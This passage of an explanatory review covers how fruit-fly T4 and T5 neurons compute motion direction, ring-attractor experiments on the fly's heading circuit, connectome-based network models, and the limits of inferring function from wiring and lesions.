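Haag and colleagues proposed a detector that multiplies the entry-side signal by the central one and divides the result by the exit-side signal. In their simulations, a detector that only multiplied or only divided responded almost as strongly to null-direction motion as to preferred motion, while one that did both hardly responded to null-direction motion. Real T4 and T5 cells are similarly selective, and remained so when Haag and colleagues blocked the output of all T4 and T5 cells with tetanus toxin. Cells with opposite preferences are therefore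 unlikely to sharpen each other's responses.

The reviewers of *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly* noted that the study included no measurements from the dendrites, where the different mechanisms were supposed to operate. They also pointed out that a response below the sum doesn't have to come from inhibition, since a cell near its maximum response would show the same shortfall.

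A follow-up, *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* (Haag, Mishra and Borst, 2017), found the same arrangement in all four subtypes of T4 and T5, which prefer upward, downward, forward and backward motion. T5 cells showed little or no amplification with dark spots 5 degrees wide, but clear amplification with spots 8 degrees wide. In both cell types, suppression peaked at smaller spot sizes than amplification did, so an experimenter who used only small stimuli could easily miss the amplification.

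### Voltage recordings without amplification

Eyal Gruntman, Sandro Romani and Michael Reiser measured voltage directly by sealing a fine glass pipette onto the cell body. This method, called *whole-cell recording*, also detects the drops in voltage that inhibition causes, which calcium indicators mostly miss. They published results on T4 in 2018 and on T5 in 2019, the latter in *The computation of directional selectivity in the Drosophila OFF motion pathway*. In T4 they found suppression and no amplification, but they ran the two-flash test in only three cells, with bars about 2 degrees wide.

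The T5 experiments were more extensive. Single flashes in 17 cells showed fast excitation across the centre and entry side of the receptive field, and slower, longer-lasting inhibition on the exit side. Pairs of flashes within the entry side gave the same peak voltage in either order, so responses there were not direction-selective. Pairs that included the exit side gave a higher peak in the preferred order. Gruntman and colleagues varied the width of the bars (4.5 or 9 degrees), their spacing and their duration, and never saw amplification. Pairs that caused more suppression in the null direction also tended to produce a larger difference between the two directions.

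They then built a passive model of each cell, with fast excitation and slow inhibition in slightly different places. They fitted it only to the cell's responses to single flashes of bars 4.5 degrees wide. Without further adjustment, it predicted the responses to narrower and wider bars, to moving bars and to drifting stripes. This is better evidence than a good fit to the motion responses would have been, because they didn't use those responses to fit the model.

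A plain sum of the flash responses did much worse, overestimating the voltage, especially for wide, fast-moving bars. These recordings are evidence against amplification, but they don't show that T5 simply adds. In the model, inhibition also shunts the excitation.

The source of the inhibition was unclear because the columnar cells that supply T5 all release acetylcholine. Gruntman and colleagues tried a model in which dark bars removed excitation instead of adding inhibition, but it made poor predictions and was less selective for direction. They suggested that the inhibition might come from CT1, a large cell that releases GABA. Fendl and colleagues later found a GABA receptor on T5 dendrites, in about as many clusters as there are GABA synapses, which makes local inhibition more plausible.

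Wienecke, Leong and Clandinin (2018), in *Linear Summation Underlies Direction Selectivity in Drosophila*, made a stronger case for addition. They measured voltage in the axon terminals of single T5 cells by imaging a protein whose brightness follows it. While recording from 18 cells, they switched narrow bars between dark and light. At each bar position, the responses to dark and light were about equal and opposite, as expected of a linear system.

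Wienecke and colleagues also showed the cells stationary stripes whose contrast rose and fell smoothly. A linear system can respond only at the frequency of its input, and T5's voltage mostly did so for six of the eight patterns, but for one pattern of finer stripes it oscillated at twice that frequency. They attributed this to cells earlier in the pathway, some of which respond to darkening but hardly at all to brightening. On this account, T5 adds its inputs linearly, even though the cells that provide them respond nonlinearly.

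It was still unclear how T5 could respond so evenly to light and dark if its inputs signalled only darkening. Ramos-Traslosheros and Silies (2021), in *The physiological basis for contrast opponency in motion computation in Drosophila*, found that three of these inputs also carry information about brightening. In Tm9, which makes more synapses onto T5 than any other input cell, calcium falls when a light bar appears. In simulations, inputs that signalled only darkening gave T5 a preference for direction but did not reproduce its smooth rise and fall in voltage. Adding one linear input at each of three places on the dendrite reproduced both. This makes linear summation more plausible but doesn't rule out Gruntman's account, which could also work with these inputs.

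### Calcium, stimulus size and the meaning of "linear"

Calcium enters a neuron through channels that open more as the voltage rises, so a small increase in voltage can cause a large increase in calcium. Wienecke and colleagues pointed out that this nonlinear relationship could produce both amplification and suppression in the calcium signal even if the voltages only add. Suppose the calcium signal is the square of the voltage when the voltage is positive, and zero otherwise.

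| Direction | Voltages from the two flashes | Combined voltage | Sum of separate calcium signals | Calcium signal from the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | +1 and +1 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 |
| Null | +1 and −1 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 |

The voltage is an exact sum in both rows, but someone who measured only calcium would report amplification in the preferred direction and suppression in the null direction. According to Gruntman and colleagues, Wienecke's group found something close to this when they imaged both signals in T5, where amplification appeared only in the calcium. Because both signals came from the same type of cell, this is good evidence that the choice of signal matters. Gruntman and colleagues accept that calcium may add the amplification, but they disagree that the voltage is linear, because in their recordings it was reliably smaller than the sum.

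Borst thought that stimulus size was a more likely explanation for the conflict over T4. Bars 2 degrees wide might be enough to reveal suppression but too narrow to reveal amplification. Narrow bars can't explain the lack of amplification in T5, because later recordings with bars up to 9 degrees wide still showed none in the voltage. This doesn't settle the question for T4, because the two cells have different inputs and T5's dendrites lack the GluClα channel that would let Mi9 amplify the response.

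Stimulus size can also hide suppression. When Haag and colleagues showed T4 cells horizontal bars 180 degrees long, the cells barely responded to single flashes, so there was almost nothing to suppress and the test showed only amplification. With bars 4.5 degrees long, the same test showed both suppression and amplification in the same type of cell, with the same calcium indicator.

A linear voltage can still be direction-selective. Adding alone can't make its average depend on direction, but its peak can differ. Suppose a flash on the entry side raises the voltage by 1 for two steps, and a flash at the centre raises it by 2 for one step.

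| Order of flashes | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry side, then centre | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Centre, then entry side | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

A reviewer of the T5 paper objected to comparing peaks because taking a maximum is itself a nonlinear operation, and the reviewer knew of no biophysical mechanism that would perform it. But a threshold could have a similar effect. If calcium entered only when the voltage exceeded 2.5, the cell would signal only motion in the preferred direction.

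The linear account therefore still needs a nonlinear step after the addition. Wienecke and colleagues compared this to the first stages of the motion-energy model, which adds signals and then squares them, whereas the correlator multiplies them directly. The argument over voltage and calcium is thus partly about which algorithm the fly uses. The cell does something like multiplication in its membrane if the voltage already exceeds the sum of the separate responses, but it adds first and amplifies later if only the calcium signal exceeds that sum.

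A passive membrane can be nonlinear, because opening or closing its synaptic channels changes the total conductance and therefore the effect of every other input. Gruntman's model of suppression and Borst's model of amplification are both passive and nonlinear. They differ in whether motion in the preferred direction ever closes inhibitory channels.

### Multiplying by removing inhibition

Christof Koch and Tomaso Poggio had suggested in 1992 that a passive membrane could multiply, and Borst applied the idea to T4. The arithmetic is easiest if the resting voltage and the inhibitory reversal potential are both 0, the excitatory reversal potential is 1, and the leak conductance is 1. With an excitatory conductance e and an inhibitory conductance i, the voltage equation becomes

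V = e / (1 + e + i)

In darkness, Mi9 keeps the inhibitory channels open, so let i start at 2. The voltage is 0, because there is no excitation and the inhibition pulls the voltage towards 0.

| Event | Calculation | Voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Excitation of 1, inhibition stays at 2 | 1 / (1 + 1 + 2) | 0.25 |
| Inhibition removed, no excitation | 0 / (1 + 0 + 0) | 0 |
| Excitation of 1 and inhibition removed | 1 / (1 + 1 + 0) | 0.5 |

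The separate effects sum to 0.25, but the combined effect is 0.5, because removing the inhibition doubles the response to excitation even though it has no effect by itself.

To see why this resembles multiplication, consider a weak excitation, so that e hardly changes the total conductance. The voltage is then approximately

V ≈ e × 1/(1 + i)

The second factor is the cell's *input resistance*, which is how much the voltage changes for a given input current. Closing inhibitory channels leaves fewer paths for current to leak out, so the resistance rises and the same excitatory current changes the voltage more. One input controls the current and the other controls the resistance, and by Ohm's law the voltage change is the product of current and resistance.

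The approximation gets worse as excitation gets stronger. If the cell multiplied exactly, removing the inhibition would triple every response, because 1/(1 + i) rises from 1/3 to 1.

| Excitatory conductance | Voltage with inhibition at 2 | Voltage with inhibition removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.091 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 1.2 |

With strong excitation, the voltage is already near its ceiling and the resistance makes little difference.

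A true product would also be zero whenever either factor was zero. Here, if the signal from Mi9's side of the receptive field is zero, the inhibition remains, but excitation still raises the voltage to 0.25. Real T4 cells do respond to single flashes, and Haag and colleagues had to add a constant to each signal in their own model partly to allow for this. Multiplying two signals that each include a constant gives, for example,

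(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab

which contains a sum as well as a product. For small signals the sum dominates, and for large ones the product does. "Does the cell add or multiply?" may therefore have the answer "both", in proportions that depend on the stimulus.

Even when removing inhibition raises the voltage by itself, the response to removing inhibition and adding excitation together usually exceeds the sum of the separate responses. According to Groschner and colleagues, exceptions can occur only if the leak's reversal potential is closer to that of excitation than to that of inhibition, which is rare.

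Unlike the algorithm proposed for the locust, this one needs no logarithms and no exponential conversion into spikes. Researchers can test it by measuring an intermediate quantity, the input resistance of a T4 cell, which should rise before the voltage does as an edge moves in the preferred direction.

### Measuring the change in resistance

Groschner and colleagues tested this prediction in living flies with whole-cell recordings from T4 and five types of cell that provide its input. They first showed the flies a flickering pattern of small squares and worked out how each cell's voltage depended on the brightness at each point. Light raised the voltage of Mi1, Tm3, Mi4 and C3 but lowered that of Mi9, which stayed active in darkness and abruptly fell silent when light reached the centre of its receptive field.

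Next they puffed glutamate onto T4 dendrites. The voltage dropped by only 3.7 mV on average, but the input resistance fell by about 25 per cent. Glutamate therefore acts mainly as shunting inhibition.

They then reduced the amount of GluClα in T4 cells with *RNA interference*, which makes a cell destroy the messenger RNA of a chosen gene and so produce less of its protein. Adding glutamate now had no effect on voltage or resistance. In the dark, with no glutamate added, the treated cells had a resting voltage 11.9 mV higher than normal cells and an input resistance of 6.70 gigaohms instead of 5.28. A current of one picoampere would therefore change the voltage by about 5.3 mV in a normal T4 cell and about 6.7 mV in a treated one. Glutamate must normally hold some of these channels open in darkness, as the mechanism requires.

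To find out what happens during motion, they moved bright and dark edges across the receptive field at 30 degrees per second, in the preferred and null directions. They recorded the responses of all five input types to the same edges, aligned them in time, and converted them into conductances in a passive model of a T4 cell. The model reproduced the cell's voltage for all four edges. When a bright edge moved in the preferred direction, most of the excitation arrived during a brief interval after Mi9's inhibition had ended and before Mi4's began.

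The fit alone is modest evidence, because the model had 12 adjustable parameters for four average voltage curves. These were a strength and a threshold for each input, plus two values for the leak. The model also omitted inputs that make up about 15 per cent of the synapses on the dendrite. Groschner and colleagues used a neural network trained on 20,000 simulations to check which other settings would fit, and their chosen values lay in the likely regions. But Gruntman's model, which has no amplification, also predicted voltages well, so predicting voltage accurately isn't enough to tell the two mechanisms apart.

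Measuring resistance directly is more informative. Groschner and colleagues repeated the same moving edge while injecting different steady currents into the cell. They calculated the input resistance at each moment by dividing the difference in voltage between repetitions by the difference in current. For a bright edge moving in the preferred direction, the resistance rose to about 147 per cent of its starting value and peaked before the voltage did. It stayed level or dipped for a bright edge moving in the null direction and for dark edges in either direction. Cells with reduced GluClα showed no such rise, because their resistance was already about as high as the normal peak.

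This result is difficult to explain if motion only opens channels. Gruntman's model adds excitatory and inhibitory conductances to a constant leak, so the total conductance can only increase and the resistance can only fall. A rise in resistance to 147 per cent means that the total conductance dropped by about a third, so some channels must have closed. The model may still describe T5 correctly, since T5 has no GluClα on its dendrites, but it leaves out part of what happens in T4.

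The measurement shows that the conditions for multiplication exist in T4, but not how much they contribute to the response. A current arriving at the peak would have at most about 1.5 times its usual effect, and the excitation may arrive slightly before or after the peak. Groschner and colleagues also used moving edges rather than the pairs of flashes that had revealed amplification in the calcium signal but not in the voltage.

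### What the cells and flies do without the channel

T4 cells without GluClα responded less to preferred motion, with the average response to a bright edge falling from 18.1 to 13.6 mV. Groschner and colleagues attribute this to the cells' higher resting voltage, which leaves less room for excitation to raise it further, rather than to the loss of any amplification from removing Mi9's inhibition. In the simplified equation, a cell without the channel has i = 0 all the time, so its response to preferred motion is 0.5, the same as in a normal cell whose inhibition has just gone. In other directions, a normal cell still has some inhibition, so its response should fall towards 0.25, while that of the cell without the channel should stay at 0.5.

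To test this, Groschner and colleagues moved bright edges in 36 directions. An edge moving in the preferred direction at 30 degrees per second reaches Mi9's column about 160 milliseconds before the central column. If it moves at 60 degrees to the preferred direction, it reaches Mi9's column only 80 milliseconds earlier, so Mi9, which is slow, has less time to fall silent. The responses at that angle, relative to those in the preferred direction, were as follows.

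| T4 cells | Response 60 degrees from preferred direction |
|---|---|
| Normal | 73% |
| GluClα reduced | 90% |
| Control: another glutamate receptor reduced | 73% |

The channel therefore sharpens the cell's tuning by weakening responses to other directions, not by strengthening the response to the preferred one. The word "amplification" can be misleading because the preferred response is large compared with what the cell would produce if the inhibition stayed on, but not compared with the response of a cell that never had the inhibition.

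The control makes it unlikely that RNA interference itself broadened the tuning. A harder objection is that losing GluClα raises both the cells' resistance and their resting voltage, bringing them nearer the ceiling set by the excitatory reversal potential. A cell near this ceiling compresses large responses more than small ones, which would flatten its tuning even if the timing of Mi9's inhibition were irrelevant. Injecting current to return the treated cells to the normal resting voltage would help separate the two effects. All the tuning measurements used the same small holding current, which steadied the recordings but would not have cancelled a 12 mV difference in resting voltage.

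Groschner and colleagues also reduced GluClα in the T4 and T5 cells of flies walking on a floating ball. Flies normally turn with a moving scene, as if correcting for drift. The treated flies turned too strongly when bright edges moved past them but responded normally to dark edges. In another test, the flies could steer a dark vertical bar by turning the ball. Normal flies kept the bar in front of them, whereas treated flies kept it there no more often than expected by chance.

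The difference between responses to bright and dark edges suggests that the fault lies in T4's dendrites, because T5 cells have GluClα only at their axon terminals. T4 cells also have it at their axon terminals, so this inference depends on its loss there mattering as little in T4 as it seems to in T5. The behaviour also can't show what arithmetic the cells perform, because we would expect cells stuck in a highly responsive state to exaggerate turning whether or not that state normally serves to multiply.

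### Where the dispute stands

The experimental results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. In T5, amplification appears in calcium but not in voltage, even with large stimuli, and the dendrites lack the channel that Mi9 uses to inhibit T4. The simplest explanation is that the T5 membrane combines excitation and inhibition, and the conversion from voltage to calcium amplifies the result. Whether to call the first step linear depends on which recordings one trusts more. Wienecke used an indicator to measure voltage in the axon terminals and found a nearly linear response, while Gruntman recorded with electrodes at the cell body and found a response smaller than the linear sum.

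In T4, closing GluClα channels raises the input resistance at the right moment, so multiplication in the membrane is a serious possibility. But if the conversion of voltage to calcium can amplify signals in T5, it can probably do so in T4 as well. The amplification that Haag and colleagues saw in T4's calcium signals is therefore weak evidence that its dendrites multiply. The stronger evidence comes mostly from the resistance measurements and the knock-down.

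Later work has not settled how much each mechanism contributes. The 2023 review *Visual processing in the fly, from photoreceptors to behavior* says only that direction selectivity "may involve both" enhancement and suppression. In simulations based on the fly's wiring, *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024) attributes T4's direction selectivity mainly to the timing of Mi4's inhibition, which would mean that suppression contributes more than enhancement.

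A more direct test would record T4's voltage response to two flashes, using spots at least 5 degrees wide and starting from darkness, when Mi9 is active. If the response to both flashes exceeded the sum of the responses to each alone in normal cells, but not in cells without GluClα, the membrane itself would be multiplying. If it never exceeded the sum, the rise in resistance would be too small or too badly timed to matter, and T4 would be adding first and amplifying later, as T5 appears to do.

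## Wiring diagrams and targeted stimulation

Reducing one channel in T4 cells helped distinguish two mechanisms because only one of them depended on that channel. Researchers can also switch on chosen neurons with light and watch how the rest of a circuit responds, or map the connections between cells with an electron microscope. In the fruit fly, they have used light to test theories of how the brain tracks the animal's heading, and a wiring diagram to build a working model of the fly's motion pathway.

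### A bump of activity that stores direction

The heading circuit includes the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped structure in the middle of the fly's brain. Its *compass neurons*, or E-PG neurons, each occupy one wedge of the ring. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, imaged calcium in all of these neurons at once while tethered flies flew inside a cylindrical display. The display turned when the fly's wingbeats showed it was trying to turn. A single patch of activity, the *bump*, moved around the ring as the fly's heading changed. The bump persisted when the display went dark, so the circuit doesn't only relay what the fly sees.

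A *ring attractor* could store a direction in this way. In this network, neurons that stand for similar directions excite one another, and those that stand for different ones inhibit one another. Excitation keeps the bump of activity going, and inhibition stops a second one from forming. If the connections are the same all the way round the ring, the bump can stay anywhere until a signal moves it.

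But a bump that persists in darkness fits other explanations too. Each neuron might sustain its own activity, or the compass neurons might copy a bump that another circuit maintains. The circuit might also be *winner-take-all*, with every neuron inhibiting every other equally and the most active one silencing the rest.

To test these explanations, Kim and colleagues created a false heading. They gave the compass neurons a light-sensitive channel that excites them, and used a laser both to image the ring and to stimulate a small patch of it. After about a second of stimulation, a new bump had formed there and the old one had disappeared. When stimulation stopped, the new bump settled to a normal size, then stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away.

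If the neurons only copied another circuit, their activity should have returned to the old heading once the light was off. If each neuron sustained its own activity, the old bump should have remained alongside the new one. Kim and colleagues also stimulated two patches at once, holding the light constant on one and increasing it on the other. With enough light on the second patch, activity at the first always faded, as expected if the neurons suppress each other.

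The slow drift is evidence against a winner-take-all circuit. Such a circuit treats all losing neurons alike, so noise should sometimes make the bump vanish and reappear far away. In a ring attractor, noise moves the bump to a neighbouring position. The two circuits implement different algorithms, because a winner-take-all circuit stores one item from a list, whereas a ring attractor stores a position on a circle, which a turning signal can shift by small steps.

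### Two ring attractors that behave alike

Kim and colleagues then compared two ring attractors with different connections. In their *local* model, neurons excite only their nearest neighbours, and inhibition is uniform. In their *global* model, the effect of one neuron on another varies with the cosine of the angle between their directions. With their settings, a neuron inhibits the one opposite it 1.75 times as strongly as one a quarter of the way round the ring. Both models could maintain a single bump of the right width in darkness, but they made different predictions about moving it.

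| | Local model | Global model |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition far from the bump | Uniform | Strongest opposite the bump |
| Input needed to make the bump jump | Same at any distance | Greater at longer distances |
| Size of the bump during that input | Less than twice normal | More than twice normal |

They first shifted a bright bar abruptly by 60 to 150 degrees. After short shifts, the bump usually slid through the positions in between. After long ones, it more often jumped, disappearing and re-forming at the new position. Both models produce a mixture of slides and jumps, but the global model needed a stronger visual signal than the flies seemed to have, since their bump was only about 1.6 times as large with a bar in view as in darkness. This test is not decisive, because the paper's supplement reports that the global model could also reproduce the proportion of jumps under different assumptions,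 for example about how the visual signal varies between trials.

Stimulating the ring with a laser allowed a more controlled test. The shallowest part of the ring needed only 15 milliwatts to activate, while deeper parts needed up to 80. Kim and colleagues therefore compared how much light at the same patch made the bump jump there from 90 and from 180 degrees away. The two amounts did not differ significantly, as the local model predicts. The size of the bump during stimulation also matched the local model and was smaller than the global model requires.

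The size of the bump is better evidence than the comparison of thresholds. A non-significant difference (p = 0.10) in an experiment with about ten flies doesn't show that the thresholds are equal, although a second experiment with three distances found no significant difference either. Kim and colleagues also simulated a range of models between the two extremes, and the bump jumped in response to such weak, narrow stimulation only in models with narrow connectivity.

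These experiments measured the net effect of one compass neuron on another, whether direct or through other cells. Kakaria and de Bivort (2017), in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model of the Entire Protocerebral Bridge*, obtained similar behaviour from a model of a neighbouring structure to which the compass neurons send signals. Stimulating the compass neurons can't by itself distinguish direct connections from a loop through that structure. Both the local and global models store heading as the position of a bump, so the choice between them is more about implementation than algorithm.

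### How a few neurons can store any direction

Later anatomical work and recordings showed how turning moves the bump. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables with a handful of neurons* (Noorman, Hulse and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups of "shift" neurons that receive signals from the compass neurons, respond to the speed of the fly's turns, and send signals back to the ring. Theorists had proposed this arrangement before anyone found it.

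The anatomy also raised a difficulty, because the fly's ring has only about 8 or 16 groups of neurons with distinct preferred directions. Theorists had expected the bump in such a small ring to have a few favoured resting positions. *The head direction circuit of two insect species* describes models based on fly and locust anatomy in which the bump usually settled at or near one of these positions within three seconds after the researchers removed the input.

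Noorman and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in ten flies walking on a ball in darkness. When the flies stopped, the bump mostly stayed where it was, with no sign of drifting towards particular positions. In several flies, it also followed slow turns smoothly.

They then showed mathematically that a small ring can store any direction if its connections have exactly the right strength. In their model, the connection between neurons j and k is

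W = J_I + J_E cos(θⱼ − θₖ)

where θⱼ and θₖ are the neurons' preferred directions, J_I is uniform inhibition and J_E is the strength of the part that varies with direction. A ring of N neurons has N − 3 values of J_E at which every position is equally stable. For six neurons, the values are 12, 4 and 2.4. At these values, one neuron at the edge of the bump falls silent exactly when another becomes active at the other edge, so the number of active neurons never changes.

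Even a small error in J_E makes the bump drift. With J_E at 3.9 instead of 4, the bump in a six-neuron ring drifts about 63 per cent of the way to the nearest resting position in 4 seconds. With J_E at 6, the same drift near a resting position takes only 0.2 seconds. Noorman and colleagues found that larger rings tolerate bigger errors and are less sensitive to noise.

The connections in this model follow a cosine, like those in the global model that Kim's experiments counted against. Noorman and colleagues describe them as local excitation and broad inhibition, which hides the similarity. Their result isn't evidence for the global model, because they used the cosine to study what small networks can do and found similar behaviour in simulations with other connection patterns.

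It is unclear whether the fly depends on such precise tuning. The bump drifted less in real flies than in the noisy model, and Noorman and colleagues suggest that properties of the individual neurons might help steady it. This is compatible with Kim's results, which rule out self-sustaining neurons as the whole explanation but not as part of it.

Wiring alone doesn't show that a circuit is a ring attractor. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* took its model's connections from anatomy, then searched for synaptic strengths that would make the circuit work as a ring attractor. The search succeeded, so the wiring permits this algorithm, but the paper didn't test whether it also permits others.

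### A network built from the fly's wiring diagram

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* applies a wiring diagram to a much larger circuit. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues combined maps of several parts of the fly's optic lobe into a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections. They wanted to know how well they could predict each neuron's activity from its connections and the circuit's task, without fitting the model to any recordings.

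| Fixed in advance | Fitted by training |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | A time constant for each cell type |
| How many synapses each connection has | A resting voltage for each cell type |
| Whether each connection excites or inhibits | The strength of one synapse for each pair of connected types |

Lappalainen and colleagues trained the fly network to estimate the motion in short videos. All cells of a type shared the same values, so training had to set only 734 numbers. A second network turned the neurons' activity into the estimate, but it received activity from only one instant at a time, so the fly network had to make the comparison over time that detecting motion requires.

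Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 copies of the network and compared the ten best with recordings from 26 studies. The median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32 cell types whose preference for brightening or darkening was known from experiments. The models also correctly made T4 direction-selective for bright edges and T5 for dark edges, while the cells that supply them were not direction-selective. When the researchers kept the wiring but set the other values at random, the network still predicted preferences for brightening or darkening well, but it predicted direction selectivity poorly, so the wiring diagram alone was not enough to predict direction selectivity.

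Training didn't always lead to the same solution. The 50 copies fell into three groups according to the behaviour of T4c, a type of T4 cell that prefers upward motion in real flies.

| T4c in the trained network | Average error on the task |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion (correct) | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

The networks with the wrong preference did almost as well as those with the right one, presumably because the second network could learn to decode a reversed signal. In the group that preferred downward motion, Mi4 and Mi9, two of the inhibitory inputs to T4, had swapped their responses to light and dark. Recording either cell would therefore show which of the two solutions the fly uses. Knowing the direction T4c prefers would also reveal how Mi4 and Mi9 respond.

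The model is less useful for deciding whether T4 multiplies its inputs in its membrane. Like the voltage recordings of Gruntman and colleagues, it shows suppression and no amplification. But each model neuron adds its inputs, and the only nonlinearity is a threshold on the signal it sends to other cells. Inhibition can't change a neuron's input resistance in such a model, so training could not have produced the mechanism that Groschner and colleagues proposed for T4.

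Some researchers predict function from wiring without training a network. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred from connections alone that six cell types in the fly's optic lobe probably respond to the orientation of edges. Recording from these cells would be a good test of how well anatomy can predict function, because the prediction was made first.

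### When wiring leaves activity undetermined

Two neurons are enough to show why wiring may not determine activity. Suppose neurons A and B excite each other through ten synapses in each direction. Each cell's activity would decay with a time constant τ of 100 milliseconds if the cell were alone. Each synapse adds a drive equal to a fraction w of the sender's activity. If both cells start equally active, their activity decays at the rate (1 − 10w)/τ.

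| Strength of one synapse, w | Time for activity to halve |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 139 ms |
| 0.09 | 693 ms |
| 0.10 | Never |

The wiring diagram is the same in all three cases, but the first pair soon forgets its input and the last remembers it indefinitely.

Recording from one neuron can remove the ambiguity. If only A is active at first, its activity is the sum of two decaying signals, with rates (1 − 10w)/τ and (1 + 10w)/τ. Measuring both rates gives w and τ. But if the synapses from A to B differ in strength from those from B to A, the recording gives only the product of the two strengths, and separating them requires recording from B as well.

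Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied the general problem in 2025. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* summarises the theoretical result that a fixed wiring diagram often permits many patterns of activity, but that recordings from a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity. For the three T4c solutions, for example, one recording from Mi4 would eliminate many of the trained networks.

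How sparsely a network is connected also affects how well its wiring predicts its activity. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each one's activity from its connections and its task. When only 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, the median correlation between reconstructed and original activity was 0.85. When 80 per cent existed, it fell to 0.38, because training had many more unknown connection strengths to set. Adding noisy measurements of those strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 in every case. Brains are sparsely connected, which is encouraging, but these reconstructions used the same kind of artificial neuron as the originals, an advantage that researchers modelling a brain don't have.

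### One rhythm from many circuits

In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed that unmeasured quantities can vary widely with little effect on a circuit's behaviour. They modelled a circuit that controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. Its neurons fire in a repeating sequence of three phases. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model, varying the synaptic strengths and cell properties, and found that widely different combinations produced almost the same rhythm.

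These circuits differ mainly in implementation, because two different sets of conductances can take a circuit through the same sequence of steps. The result still complicates experiments on algorithms. If animals also produce the same rhythm with different combinations of conductances, a model built from several animals' average values may not behave like any of them. A model that reproduces the rhythm may also have the wrong synaptic strengths, and so wrongly predict the effects of a drug or an injury.

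Larger models have the same problem. In *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* (2017), Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues say that structurally realistic models of spiking networks remain underconstrained even with the best available connectivity data. They therefore recommend exploring the whole range of values the data allow.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

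*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applies neuroscientists' methods to a system in which every connection and the exact function of every part are known. The system is the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and the Atari video game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip through a microscope and traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors. This allowed Jonas and Kording to simulate it accurately enough to run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which they treated as three behaviours.

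When applied to the processor's wiring diagram, an algorithm for finding cell types in brains sorted the transistors into several groups by their connections, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. Some of the groups corresponded to different jobs, such as storing a state or inverting a signal, but the analysis didn't reveal how the processor carries out instructions. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* raises a similar concern. A clustering algorithm recovered well-studied circuits from the fly's wiring, but it is unclear under what dynamics those circuits would perform distinct computations.

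Next, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. These transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, and each game may depend on an operation that the others don't need. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that the chip contains "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

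A processor is arguably an unfair test because it is built to run any program. A game's instructions are stored in a cartridge outside the chip, so damaging transistors could not directly reveal the game's algorithm. Many neurons are more specialised than transistors. Jonas and Kording mention that removing H1, a single motion-sensitive neuron in the fly, can have a marked effect on behaviour. Brains are also noisier and more redundant than chips, and they can reorganise after an injury.

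Jonas and Kording argue that most of the differences between the chip and a brain should make the chip easier to understand, since it is small and deterministic, has one type of transistor, and experimenters can manipulate any part of it. This addresses the complaint about noise but not the one about general-purpose machinery. They also accept that the lesions might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation instead of playing a game.

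The chip experiment is therefore strong evidence against inferring a part's function from what fails without it. It is weaker evidence against experiments like Kim's, in which researchers began with two explicit models and looked for a measurement for which the models predicted different results. Jonas and Kording had no rival hypotheses about the processor, and finding which transistors a game needs is less informative than testing such hypotheses.

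Removing parts one at a time also misses redundancy, where either of two components can do the job. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, since 30 neurons have more than a billion subsets. *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* (Ramaswamy, 2019) argues that no cleverer procedure avoids this problem in general. Ramaswamy proves that some questions, such as finding the smallest set of neurons sufficient for a behaviour, are at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a fast method. This is true even if the experimenter knows the wiring diagram.

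Ramaswamy concludes that the number of experiments must grow exponentially with the number of neurons unless P = NP, which would mean that fast methods exist for all those problems. But assuming P ≠ NP rules out only methods that scale as a power of the number of neurons, and a stronger assumption is needed to show exponential growth. The proof also concerns the worst case. Choosing between a local and a global ring attractor is much easier than finding every set of neurons that could sustain a behaviour.

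### Which biological details narrow the choice

Whittington and Dorrell suggest that researchers may not need to measure everything. They distinguish details that constrain which algorithms a brain can use from details that only help it run whichever algorithm it has. They expect much of the constraint to come from two simple facts: firing rates can't be negative, and activity uses energy.

For example, two neurons might have to represent two independent quantities, x and y, each equally likely to be −1 or +1. In a separate code, one neuron represents x and the other y. In a mixed code, one represents (x + y)/√2 and the other (x − y)/√2. Both codes contain the same information, and a linear circuit could work equally well with either. If rates could be negative, both codes would also require the same total activity, measured as the average squared rate summed over both neurons. But rates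 can't be negative, so each neuron needs a constant added to its activity.

| Code | Cost if rates can be negative | Cost if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 2 | 4 |
| Mixed | 2 | 6 |

The separate code now uses less energy. Apart from scale, these are the same sums and differences that made two linear circuits with different wiring impossible to tell apart by their outputs. A preference for low energy use could therefore favour one of two circuits that input–output data can't distinguish.

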